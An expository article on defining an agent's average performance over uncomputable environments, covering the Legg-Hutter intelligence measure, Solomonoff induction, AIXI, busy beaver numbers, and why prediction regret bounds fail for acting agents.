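# Defining an agent's average performance over classes of uncomputable environments

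## Agents, environments and the limits of computation

An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. Its average performance over a class of environments is a single number for how well it does across all of them, which lets theorists compare agents without choosing one task in advance. In the best-known proposal, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scored an agent in every environment whose behaviour a computer program can calculate, and gave more weight to environments with shorter programs. There are vastly more environments that no program can calculate. These have no shortest program, so the Legg-Hutter rule does not determine how much each should count. Several rival answers exist, all drawing on the same few ideas from probability and the theory of computation.

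### The agent and its environment

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) formally set out the usual model, which runs in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment produces an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take after each history. The model leaves out the agent's inner workings, so the theory treats an agent and its policy as the same thing. The policy may be a program, a function that no program computes or, in one example from *Universal Intelligence*, a human pushing buttons.

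Legg and Hutter illustrate the model with a Two Coins Game. In each cycle the agent guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and two heads come up a quarter of the time. Always guessing 1 therefore earns an average of 0.5 per cycle, and always guessing 2 earns an average of 0.25.

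One can turn an endless stream of rewards into a score by multiplying the reward in cycle *i* by γ^i, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of all the γ^i so that the score cannot exceed 1. The expected score is the value of the policy π in the environment μ, written V(π, μ). In the fair game, "always guess 1" has value 0.5 whatever the discount. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.9, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head 18%, so "always guess 1" drops to 0.18 while "always guess 2" rises to 0.81. Legg and Hutter did not use γ and instead allowed only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which builds the preference for early or late rewards into the environment. Under both definitions, value lies between 0 and 1.

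The guesses in this game do not affect the coins. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) calls an agent in that position passive. A predictor, which only forecasts the next symbol of a sequence, is always passive, and a mistake has no effect on it beyond the current cycle. In chess, by contrast, a bad move changes every later position. Results about predictors therefore do not automatically apply to agents whose actions change what happens next.

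### What programs can and cannot calculate

An environment is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. The program does not have to predict the actual outcomes. For example, the Two Coins Game with fair coins is computable because a very short program can give the probability of each toss as one half, even though no program can print a typical infinite sequence of tosses.

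The classic uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose one could. Then we could use it to write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text. If it would, D loops forever; otherwise, D halts. When given its own text, D therefore halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist.

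The halting problem gives a simple example of an uncomputable environment. All programs are numbered, and in cycle *n* the agent guesses whether program *n* halts, receiving reward 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards are well defined and deterministic, since each program either halts or does not. But no program can calculate them, because it would then solve the halting problem.

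The busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how hard it can be to find even the first few values of an uncomputable function. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that uses a fixed number of internal states to control how it reads and writes symbols on a tape. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Scott Aaronson (2020) defines BB(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes on a blank tape. The mathematics wiki nLab, on its page *busy beaver function*, lists the first four values as 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Their computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. BB(6) is unknown, but nLab gives a lower bound of a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below.

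Running a machine for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but showing that it never halts takes a mathematical proof. Aaronson points out in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* that no general method finds such proofs. Even exact rules for a machine's behaviour may not settle whether it halts. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge derived and formally proved arithmetical rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines, but it is still unknown whether any of them halts, according to iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026).

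BB outgrows every computable function. If a program could calculate any upper bound on BB(n), one could run an n-state machine for that many steps and conclude that it never halts if it was still running. Aaronson (2021) states more generally in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* that computing anything that grows as fast as BB is equivalent to solving the halting problem.

A program can approximate some uncomputable quantities. Take a program *p* and the number that is 1 if *p* halts and 0 if it does not. A computer can start with the estimate 0, run *p*, and raise the estimate to 1 if *p* stops. The estimate never falls and is eventually right, but while it is 0, nobody can tell in general whether it will stay there. A quantity with such a rising series of estimates is lower semicomputable. One with a falling series is upper semicomputable, and one with both is computable, because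 the two series close in on it from either side. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also uses a weaker notion, limit computability, which requires a program's estimates to converge on the right answer but lets them move up and down on the way, with no sign of when they are close. An ordinary computer cannot approximate a function that is not limit computable.

### Oracles

To go further, theorists assume a halting oracle, a device that nobody could build, which always correctly determines whether a given program will ever stop. A computer with this oracle could calculate BB(n) for any *n* by querying it about each n-state machine, running the ones that halt, and recording the longest run.

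Even a computer with a halting oracle cannot decide whether every program that uses the oracle halts, by the same argument Turing used for ordinary programs. An oracle for this harder problem allows a new class of programs with its own undecidable halting problem, and so on without end. Logicians call the resulting series of levels the arithmetical hierarchy. They place a question in it by counting the alternating layers of "there is" and "for all" in its statement. "Program *p* halts" has one layer, because it means that there is a step at which *p* stops. "Program *p* halts on every input" has two, because it means that for all inputs there is such a step, and a computer with an ordinary halting oracle cannot decide it in every case.

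### Simplicity as program length

Weighting environments by simplicity requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but most strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. K depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, a machine that can run every program and so acts as the programming language. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. K is upper semicomputable but not computable. A search can lower its estimate of K each time it finds a shorter program that produces the object, but a still shorter one may be among those that have not finished running.

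Ray Solomonoff had put program length to work in the 1960s, to predict sequences. Feed a universal machine a program whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string *x*. Since a particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ),

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Legg compares two programs in the language C. The program that prints 1 forever takes a single short line, while one that prints the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. M therefore gives far more probability to the string of ones. In Solomonoff induction, the forecast probability of a next symbol is the M of the string with that symbol attached, divided by the M of the string so far. Up to a constant factor, M is also a mixture of all lower semicomputable distributions μ, each with weight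 2^(−K(μ)). Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable distribution μ generates a binary sequence, the expected squared errors in the mixture's forecast probabilities sum to at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) over the whole infinite sequence. The theorem applies only to predictors and to sequences with a computable source.

M is lower semicomputable. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add each program's share once its output begins with *x*, but it cannot rule out that a program with no output so far will contribute later. The forecasts are ratios of these values, and Leike and Hutter place them one level higher, among the limit computable functions.

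Hutter extended the construction from forecasts to actions, and called the resulting agent AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it in one line, which for a life of two cycles comes to this:

first action = the a₁ that maximises Σ(x₁) max(a₂) Σ(x₂) (r₁ + r₂) · ξ(x₁x₂ | a₁a₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the environment's outputs in the first and second cycles, each consisting of an observation and a reward. ξ is the total weight of all programs that would produce these outputs in response to the two actions, where each program has weight 2^(−length). The sums average over the possible outputs. The maximum over a₂ comes between them because the agent chooses its second action after seeing x₁. As the history grows, programs that contradict it no longer contribute to ξ.

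Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit computable. Leike and Hutter later showed that by default it is not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is hard to establish that they are tied, even though either would do. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best value avoids this problem, and with a suitable definition of value it is limit computable.

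### The Legg-Hutter score

The score that Legg and Hutter proposed, which they called universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

To apply K to an environment, one writes the environments in a numbered list and takes the length of the shortest program that prints the environment's number. Legg notes that the size of the number itself would be misleading, because 2^1000 is enormous but easy to describe, while a far smaller number made of 100 random bits is not. His list contains all lower semicomputable environments because a program can generate that list, whereas no program can generate a list of exactly the computable ones.

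The infinite sum that defines Υ is at most 1 because no valid program in the programming language is the beginning of another. If 01 is a program, for example, then 010 and 0111 are not. Suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly and read the results as bits. The sequence can begin with at most one valid program, so the probabilities that it begins with each program *p*, 2^(−length of p), add up to at most 1. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) are some of these probabilities, one for each environment, so they also add up to at most 1. Since no value exceeds 1, neither does Υ. Equal positive weights would not work, because their sum over an infinite list of environments would be infinite.

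An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, not on its difficulty. An intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does has a tiny weight, though every agent succeeds in it. An agent that can learn to predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111… outscores the chess computer Deep Blue, because those sequences have much shorter programs than chess. Legg concedes that the measure becomes somewhat counter-intuitive when it compares such specialised agents.

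AIXI has the highest score of any agent because the score is a weighted average over environments, with the same weights that AIXI uses to plan. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, that another agent may well still earn more in an individual environment.

### Averages over chance, time and environments

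An agent's value in a single environment is already an average over chance. In the fair coin game, the value of 0.5 is the mean over the ways the coins might fall.

The value also contains something like an average over time, because of the discounts. Legg imagines one agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle and another that explores for 90 cycles, earning 0.1 in each, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent leads by 50 to 19, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 919 to 500. With the discounts γ^i, the explorer has the higher value only if γ exceeds about 0.991. This comparison also involves only a single environment.

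A class average is a weighted average of one policy's values in different environments. Suppose the class consists of the fair coin game and the game with 90% heads. With equal weights, "always guess 1" averages 0.34 and "always guess 2" averages 0.53. If the fair game receives nine tenths of the weight, the order reverses, with "always guess 1" averaging 0.468 and "always guess 2" averaging 0.306.

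One can formally treat the average over a class of environments as part of the average over chance. To do this, one defines a large environment that first selects μ by lottery, with probability equal to its weight, and then runs μ. If the weights sum to less than one, the remaining probability gives zero reward. A policy's value in this large environment equals its class average, and Legg uses this identity to write Υ(π) as the value of π in the mixture ξ. The identity is correct, but it obscures where the probabilities come from. Each environment determines its own probabilities, such as the bias of a coin, while whoever defines the score chooses the lottery's.

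### More environments than programs

Legg and Hutter considered a sum over all environments but rejected it. They argued that no computer could test an agent in an uncomputable environment, and that most environments would be infinitely complex, with little structure to learn from. The first argument is weakened by the fact that their own score is uncomputable too, though one can at least run an agent in a sample of the environments that count towards it. Legg and Hutter also saw no evidence that the physical world exceeds what a Turing machine can simulate. Genewein and colleagues call the assumption that the world is computable widely accepted but not entirely undisputed. They also point out that AIXI is itself uncomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI agent is uncomputable and lies outside the class over which the first one averages.

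We can see how much the restriction leaves out by counting. Every program is a finite string of bits, so we can list all programs from shortest to longest. The computable environments are therefore countably infinite, meaning that they can be arranged in an infinite list.

The Two Coins Game shows that there are uncountably many environments. Let θ be the probability of heads, so that each θ between 0 and 1 gives a different game. Given any list of these numbers written as decimals, we can construct a number that is not on it. Its *n*th digit is 5, unless the *n*th number on the list has a 5 in that place, in which case it is 4. The new number differs from every entry in at least one digit, so no list can be complete. Since there are only countably many programs, all but countably many values of θ have no program that prints their digits, and the games with those values are uncomputable.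 If weight is spread evenly over θ, the computable values together receive weight zero.

An uncomputable environment has no shortest program. Legg sets K to infinity for a sequence that no program produces, and 2^(−∞) is zero, so the formula for Υ, taken literally, gives uncomputable environments zero weight. Programs that call a halting oracle can describe some uncomputable environments, but each such program is still a finite string, so scores that use oracles also cover only countably many environments.

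No choice of weights can give every environment in an uncountable class a positive weight. If the weights add up to 1, fewer than ten environments can each have a weight above 1/10, fewer than a hundred can each have a weight above 1/100, and so on. Every positive weight exceeds one of these thresholds, so at most countably many environments can have positive weight. Each of the others must have a weight of zero. An average can still include them by assigning weight to sets of environments, much as an interval has positive length although each of its points has length zero.

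## Doing without an average: matching every computable rival

No set of weights can give every uncomputable environment a positive share. Instead of averaging an agent's values over environments, we can check whether it ever falls far behind any computable rival. These rivals are countable, unlike the environments. Solomonoff's mixture M passes this test on every possible sequence when the agent only predicts, but no policy passes it when the agent's actions change what happens next.

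The argument for this approach comes from an online discussion. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) objected that Solomonoff induction assumes a computable universe and that nobody has a reason to assume this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied that M does not require this assumption and is meant to beat any computable probability distribution that someone could put over the universe. Even if a person is convinced that physics is uncomputable, their forecasts are already in the mixture if their reasoning is computable. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat M in a prediction game.

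On this view, the programs in the mixture are methods of reasoning, and they include every forecasting rule that a program can carry out, even one designed by somebody who thinks the world is uncomputable. If they were read as descriptions of the world, they would cover only computable worlds. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, distinguishes two claims about M. The claim that M is reliable, meaning that its forecasts converge on the truth, requires the data to have a computable source. The claim that M is optimal, meaning that it does about as well as any available method, requires only that the available methods be computable. The second assumption is much easier to defend because, in the words of the statistician Schervish, whom Sterkenburg quotes, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

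### The log-loss theorem

The theorem measures predictors by log loss. If a predictor gave probability *p* to the symbol that occurred, it loses −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, about 3.3 bits for 0.1, and 0 bits for 1. The probabilities that a predictor ρ gives to the successive symbols of a string *x* multiply to ρ(x), its probability for the whole string. Since the logarithm turns products into sums, its total loss on *x* is −log₂ ρ(x).

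For every computable predictor ρ and every string *x*,

loss of M on x ≤ loss of ρ on x + K(ρ) + c,

where the constant c depends only on the universal machine.

The proof starts by showing that M gives *x* at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ρ gives it. M(x) is the probability that the universal machine's output begins with *x* when its program comes from coin tosses. The first tosses might spell out a fixed instruction, "draw a sample from the following distribution", followed by the shortest program for ρ. The instruction takes c bits and the program K(ρ) bits, so this happens with probability 2^(−K(ρ)−c).

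The machine then reads the remaining tosses as the binary digits of a number *y* between 0 and 1. Suppose ρ gives the symbol 0 a probability of 0.8 at the start. The machine prints 0 if *y* is below 0.8 and 1 otherwise. It divides the part of the interval that contains *y* again, in proportion to ρ's next forecast, prints the corresponding symbol, and continues in this way. The values of *y* for which the output begins with *x* form an interval of length ρ(x). Fair tosses spread *y* evenly, so the output begins with *x* with probability ρ(x). Other programs can only add to M(x), and therefore

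M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)−c) · ρ(x).

This is the property called dominance. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the theorem.

The proof doesn't depend on the source of *x*, which could be a computable process, an uncomputable one, or an adversary who knows exactly how M works. The bound also doesn't depend on the string's length, so M never falls more than K(ρ) + c bits behind ρ, even over an infinite sequence.

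Yudkowsky gave a short version of this proof in 2009, with the caveat "unless I've missed something". A later forum post, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, confirmed the claim and added that it holds "even if the universe is uncomputable and loves the human". Its author found it tricky to show that a mixture of programs that print strings is also a mixture of probability distributions. The sampling procedure above makes that connection for computable distributions. A commenter noted that M is closely related to multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for combining expert advice.

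M's probabilities for the next symbol being 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. The theorem still holds, and scaling the two probabilities up so that they add up to 1 can only lower M's loss.

### A rival of 1,000 bits

Suppose the shortest program for ρ has 1,000 bits, and ρ gives probability 0.8 to every symbol that actually occurs. It loses about 0.32 bits per symbol, or 321,928 bits over a million symbols. Leaving aside the constant c, M loses at most 322,928 bits, while a forecaster that always assigns probability 0.5 loses a million. M's disadvantage against ρ is therefore at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol, and this bound shrinks as the sequence grows.

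Early on, the comparison with ρ gives only a weak limit on M's loss. After 1,000 symbols ρ has lost 322 bits, so the limit for M is 1,322, which is worse than the coin forecaster's loss of 1,000. But the coin forecaster is also a computable rival, with a very short program, so M cannot fall far behind it either. The theorem holds for all rivals at once, so the lowest limit applies. In this example, ρ gives a lower limit than the coin forecaster after about 1,475 symbols.

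Sterkenburg shows how a mixture produces this change. After each symbol, the mixture multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability the predictor gave that symbol, then rescales the weights. The 1,000-bit rival starts with a weight around 2^1000 times smaller than the coin forecaster's. Each symbol multiplies the ratio of the rival's weight to the coin forecaster's by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Since 1.6^1475 is about 2^1000, the two weights are about equal after 1,475 symbols.

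If a 1,000-bit rival predicts every symbol with certainty, M's total loss is at most 1,000 bits plus c. Each symbol to which M gave a probability of one half or less adds at least 1 bit to its loss, so this can happen only about 1,000 times. If the rival is imperfect, the theorem limits only the difference in total loss, so M may do worse than ρ on one stretch and make up for it on another. On some uncomputable sequences, the symbol M gives the higher probability is wrong every time, yet M's total log loss stays within the bound.

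A thousand bits is also small for a rival. A forecasting system with a lot of specialist knowledge could have a K in the billions, and the theorem would then guarantee almost nothing on any realistic amount of data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that M may do worse than other methods on short sequences and specific problems, and suggests giving M the existing knowledge as well.

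Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, turned that suggestion into a theorem. They let every program in the mixture consult a store of data, *q*, which could be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. They call *q* an oracle, although it need not answer any halting questions. The resulting predictor M^q falls behind a rival with code *p* by at most

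log₂ ( M^(p and q)(x) / M^q(x) ) bits, plus a constant.

The numerator is the probability that *x* would receive if the mixture were given the rival's code as well as *q*. The formula measures how much the code helps in predicting *x*, beyond what *q* already provides. Suppose a rival's code contains 1,000 random bits. If the bits are unrelated to the data, K(ρ) may exceed 1,000, but the new bound is close to the constant. If they are the next 1,000 coin tosses in the sequence, the rival can lead by about 1,000 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that nobody could deliberately write such a rival, since no short program creates information about data it has not been given.

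### An orb that emits Chaitin's constant

Suppose astronomers find an orb that emits the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, Ω, one after another. Ω is the probability that a universal machine will halt if coin tosses supply its program. The first *n* digits of Ω would settle the halting problem for every program of up to *n* bits. One would run all programs in parallel, add 2^(−length) to a total whenever one halts, and wait until the total reaches the number formed by those digits. Any program of up to *n* bits that is still running then will never halt, because halting would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω.

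A human, Bob, works out the first few digits of Ω by hand, sees that they match the orb's, and correctly concludes that the orb emits Ω. His calculation helps him predict those few digits but not the ones that follow. No program much shorter than *n* bits prints the first *n* digits of Ω, so no computable predictor can do better than a coin forecaster on them by more than a constant number of bits in total. Bob has to guess the later digits, and M predicts them about as well as he does, even though none of its programs prints all of Ω.

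Bob can still use the orb. Suppose mathematicians later announce which programs halt, and Bob predicts their announcements from the digits the orb has already emitted. A program can do this too, because the digits are now part of the record. Bob's method is therefore one of M's computable rivals, and M falls behind it by at most the length of the method's description. M contains programs that use the digits as a halting oracle once they have appeared, even though none of its hypotheses specifies all the digits in advance.

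When two orbs emit the same digits in turn, a coin forecaster loses 2*n* bits over *n* digits from each. A computable predictor that gives each of the first orb's digits a probability of one half, and then predicts that the second orb will repeat it, loses only *n*. Its program is short, so M loses at most *n* bits plus a small constant. A rival with a halting oracle could calculate the digits and lose nothing, but the theorem applies only to computable rivals.

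The limit on M's total loss does not guarantee that M eventually assigns high probability to each repeated digit. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on sequences that follow a simple rule in some places and are unrestricted elsewhere. Ordinary M can fail to learn the rule, but the version whose probabilities add up to 1 learns every computable rule of this kind.

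Some uncomputable sequences are much easier to predict than the digits of Ω. One example is the earlier game of guessing whether program *n* halts. The answers for the first *N* programs contain little information, because anyone who knows how many of these programs halt can run them all until that many have stopped. A program that includes *N* and this count can print all the answers. For a million programs, the two numbers take fewer than 60 bits to write down, so M loses at most about 60 bits plus a constant on a million answers. The count has to be supplied for each *N*, so no single program prints the whole infinite sequence this way. M gives weight to the programs for every *N*, and it does far better here than the coin forecaster. This supports the treatise's claim that M works well even in non-computable environments, but the digits of Ω show that it doesn't work well in all of them.

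### Objections to the guarantee

The guarantee is relative to other computable methods, so if they all perform badly on a sequence, M may perform just as badly. Sterkenburg compares the argument to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who conceded that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, and hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. The guarantee is a reasonable answer for someone choosing a method, since there is no better computable one to switch to. But unlike a class average, it does not measure how well M performs, since we can know that M is never more than 1,000 bits behind a rival without knowing how well either performs.

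The rivals' computability is also open to question. Dai asked what would happen if humans augmented themselves with uncomputable physics and began to "start thinking uncomputable thoughts". One reply is that a human brain has finite memory and speed, so a program could in principle reproduce whatever it does. Another is that an uncomputable device counts as part of the environment, so M can learn to use its answers, as it does with the orb. This second reply holds only if the answers appear in the sequence M sees. If Bob had a halting oracle in his head and M saw only the orb, Bob's lead over M would grow by about one bit per digit, without limit. We also can't settle the matter by saying that human reasoning is computable in the world as we know it, because a world with uncomputable physics might contain different reasoners.

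Dai raised the subtler possibility of a computable reasoner with some uncomputable beliefs. A person could believe that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and take a bet that pays BB(101), without being able to calculate either number. The person only has to prove that one option has the higher expected payoff. Yudkowsky answered that M predicts any concrete sequence of sensory data as well as any computable mixture does, and asked for a natural decision problem in which such beliefs would help. Both points are compatible with the theorem, because it covers rivals whose forecast probabilities a program can calculate, while Dai's reasoner compares options without calculating a forecast.

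M is itself uncomputable, so it is not one of the methods that it matches. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor could take its place. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that calculates the predictor's forecast for each symbol and then prints a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol, while a rival that runs the same program loses nothing. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's construction rigorous, also noted in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) that no computable measure dominates all the others.

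Approximating M does not solve this problem. A user has to decide when to stop calculating and issue a forecast. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that M is not a practical algorithm but defend it as the ideal that methods could approach with unlimited computing power. The theorem supports this more modest role for M as a standard for judging predictors, which does not require anyone to run it.

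The theorem does not establish M as the only possible standard, either. Abram Demski, another participant in the 2009 discussion, pointed out that other uncomputable distributions dominate M. Sterkenburg adds that a plain mixture of all computable predictors offers the same kind of guarantee with any positive weights. If a rival has weight *w*, the mixture falls behind it by at most −log₂ *w* bits. The approach still needs weights, but it assigns them to rivals instead of environments. Different weights change how soon the mixture catches up with a particular rival, but its total disadvantage remains finite even on an endless sequence.

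### Why the guarantee fails for agents

Everything so far has concerned predictors. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a simple example, HeavenHell, in which an agent can do irreparable damage with its first action. In the environment μ₀, if the first action is 0, every reward from then on is 1, and if it is 1, every reward is 0. In a second environment, μ₁, the two actions have the opposite effects. Both environments are computable by very short programs.

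The policy "always 0" has value 1 in μ₀, and "always 1" has value 1 in μ₁. A policy that does not know which environment it is in cannot match both rivals. If it begins with 0, it has value 0 in μ₁, and if it begins with 1, it has value 0 in μ₀. Randomising does not help, because a policy that begins with 0 with probability *p* has value *p* in μ₀ and 1 − *p* in μ₁, so in one of them it falls short of the better rival by at least one half. In undiscounted reward, it loses at least *m*/2 over *m* cycles, so no constant can bound the loss.

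After the first reward, the agent knows exactly which environment it is in and can predict every later reward perfectly, so a lack of information after the first cycle doesn't explain the failure. An agent that has fallen into the trap knows that it will receive 0 forever and can do nothing about it. A predictor that makes the corresponding mistake, expecting 0000… when the sequence is 1111…, gets the first symbol wrong but can do better on the second.

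The argument fails for agents because it requires a shared history. The log-loss theorem compares M and ρ on the same string *x*, which does not depend on their forecasts, but agents that act differently can produce different histories. The mixture ξ that AIXI uses still dominates every computable environment, and Hutter shows that its forecasts converge on the true probabilities along the history that the agent's own actions produce. But the successful rival earned its rewards in a different history, and accurate forecasts cannot lead the agent to that history.

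Even without a trap, an agent can make far more errors than a predictor. In Hutter's second example, OnlyOne, the agent can choose from many actions, but only one ever earns a reward. The agent has to try them one by one, so for every policy there is an environment in which it tries almost all the others first. If specifying the right action takes about 20 bits, finding it can take around a million attempts. For a deterministic sequence with a 20-bit program, a predictor would make only about 20 errors, plus a constant, because it sees the correct symbol after each error, while the agent learns only that one more action was wrong. With 1,000 bits, the predictor would make about 1,000 errors, while the agent could make about 2^1000.

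Hutter concluded that bounds like those for sequence prediction "can hold for no active agent". One weaker standard he tried was to count the agent's wrong decisions in the history it had actually produced. The fatal first action in HeavenHell then counts as one error, however much reward the agent loses as a result. Hutter thought this fairer, since the agent had no information that would have helped it choose better. But if agents were scored on such errors, one that earns nothing for the rest of time would score almost as well as one that earns the maximum.

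No policy can match every computable rival in both of these computable environments, so none can do so in a larger class that also contains uncomputable ones. Averaging still gives each policy a score. If μ₀ and μ₁ have equal weight, the average is (*p* + (1 − *p*))/2, so every policy scores one half. If the weights are unequal, the best policies take the first action that suits the environment with more weight.

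## Environments built to make Solomonoff induction lose

The log-loss theorem holds for every sequence, but log loss is only one way to score a predictor. In the 2009 discussion, Dai argued that under other scores a very simple rival can outscore M by an unbounded margin, and he constructed several uncomputable sequences to show it. In all of them M only predicts or bets, and its choices never change the next symbol, so traps don't cause these losses.

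### The contrary sequence

Dai imagined a being that uses a hypercomputer, a device that can calculate uncomputable functions, to make M's best guess wrong every time. Before each symbol, the being calculates which symbol M gives the higher probability and emits the other one. If M gives 0 a probability of 0.7, for example, the next symbol is 1. If M gives both symbols equal probability, we can count that as a guess of 0.

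The rival is a program that always guesses 0. It is right whenever M guesses 1, which happens infinitely often. If M guessed 0 in every round after some point, the sequence would be all 1s from then on. Some program prints that sequence, so M would eventually guess 1, a contradiction. M never scores a point, so the rival's lead grows without limit.

The idea goes back to Putnam's argument against computable predictors. The contrary sequence for M, however, is uncomputable, because M would learn any sequence that a program could print. Therefore, no computable predictor can predict it perfectly, and one that always predicts 0 also gets many symbols wrong.

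Yudkowsky compared this to an environment that places ladies and tigers behind doors so that a given decision process always picks a tiger. He expected M's probabilities to approach one half on such a sequence. M would still guess wrong every time, but by such a small margin that its total loss would be only finitely greater than that of a forecaster who treats the sequence as fair coin flips.

The log-loss theorem confirms this. The coin forecaster loses exactly *n* bits on *n* symbols, so M loses at most *n* bits plus a constant, say 10 bits. M also loses at least one bit on each symbol, because it never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half. Its losses beyond one bit per symbol therefore total at most 10 bits, however long the sequence. Each time M gives the wrong symbol a probability of 0.6, it loses 1.32 bits, or 0.32 more than the coin forecaster, so this can happen at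 most 31 times. A probability of 0.51 adds 0.029 bits, so that can happen at most 343 times. The same reasoning applies to any margin, so M's probabilities converge on one half.

"Always 0" does far worse by this measure. It gives the symbol 1 a probability of zero, so it suffers an infinite log loss the first time a 1 appears. Sterkenburg notes that such a predictor drops out of the mixture. A more cautious version that gives 0 a probability of 0.99 would lose 0.0145 bits on each 0 and 6.64 bits on each 1. The two symbols are equally common in the contrary sequence in the long run. Otherwise, a forecaster that favoured the more common one would beat the coin, and therefore M, by an unlimited amount. The cautious version thus loses about 3.3 bits per symbol, while M loses about 1.

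Which predictor is better therefore depends on whether we count errors or bits. Dai pointed out that counting errors is also a standard measure, and quoted a paper in which Hutter bounds M's expected number of errors. If a predictor that knows the true distribution makes finitely many errors in expectation, then so does M. But these bounds, unlike the log-loss theorem, require a computable source, so they do not apply to the contrary sequence.

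### Betting on busy beaver numbers

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural example, without a superintelligent adversary. Dai had already tried one in 2008, with a sequence of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, and so on. He asked for the probability that another zero will ever appear. During a long run of ones, the probability M assigns to this falls towards 0, because the programs that print ones forever gain more and more of the weight. A mathematician who suspects that the run lengths are busy beaver numbers would remain confident that another zero is coming.

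Yudkowsky doubted that this was a fair comparison. M forecasts the next symbol, and he thought that a question about the whole future should be given to M as a separate input, as it is to the human. Confidence that another 0 will come also leads to a large log loss on long runs of ones. For instance, a forecaster could give 0 a probability of 1/(r + 2) after *r* ones. The probability that the run lasts at least *r* symbols is then 1/(r + 1), which falls to zero as *r* grows, so the forecaster is certain that the run will end. But it loses log₂(r + 1) bits on a run of *r* ones, whereas M's loss on the ones stays below a fixed limit however long the run is.

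Dai's 2009 version uses bets on the next symbol instead. The run lengths are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, with the number of states doubling each time. The first three are 1, 6 and 107, so the first three zeros appear in rounds 2, 9 and 117. The fourth zero comes after another BB(8) ones, and BB(8) is larger than a power tower of fifteen tens.

In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 earns 1 if the symbol is 0, and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 earns 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), whatever the symbol is. By round 117, a player who always bets 0 has collected 3, and one who always bets 1 has less than 10^(−28). But during the next run the second player collects BB(8)/2^100, which is still enormous. The later runs are even longer, so "always bet 1" stays ahead.

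Dai's claim that "always bet 1" is better than any other computable strategy is slightly too strong, because a program could have the first few zeros written into it. If it bets 0 in rounds 2, 9 and 117, and 1 in all the others, it finishes almost 3 ahead. But no computable strategy can get ahead by an unlimited amount. To gain on "always bet 1" during a run, a strategy must bet on 0 in the right round and place fewer than 2^100 bets on 0 in that run. We could then calculate the next run length from the earlier ones, the strategy's program and the number of the winning bet, which takes about 100 bits to write down. For large *n*, a machine with fewer than 2^(n+1) states could therefore calculate BB(2^(n+1)) and then keep running for longer than that before it halts, which the definition of BB rules out.

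A player who uses M's forecasts to maximise expected payoff bets on 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2^(−100), because the expected payoff of that bet equals the probability of a 0. Dai argued that this happens in many rounds where the next bit is 1. Once the record contains a run of BB(2^n) ones, a program needs few extra bits to refer to the run's length. For example, a program can copy the record so far and put the next 0 after 2·BB(2^n) ones. If that instruction takes 30 extra bits, M assigns a 0 in that round a probability of very roughly 2^(−30), far above the threshold. The player bets on 0 and gets nothing, while "always bet 1" earns another 2^(−100).

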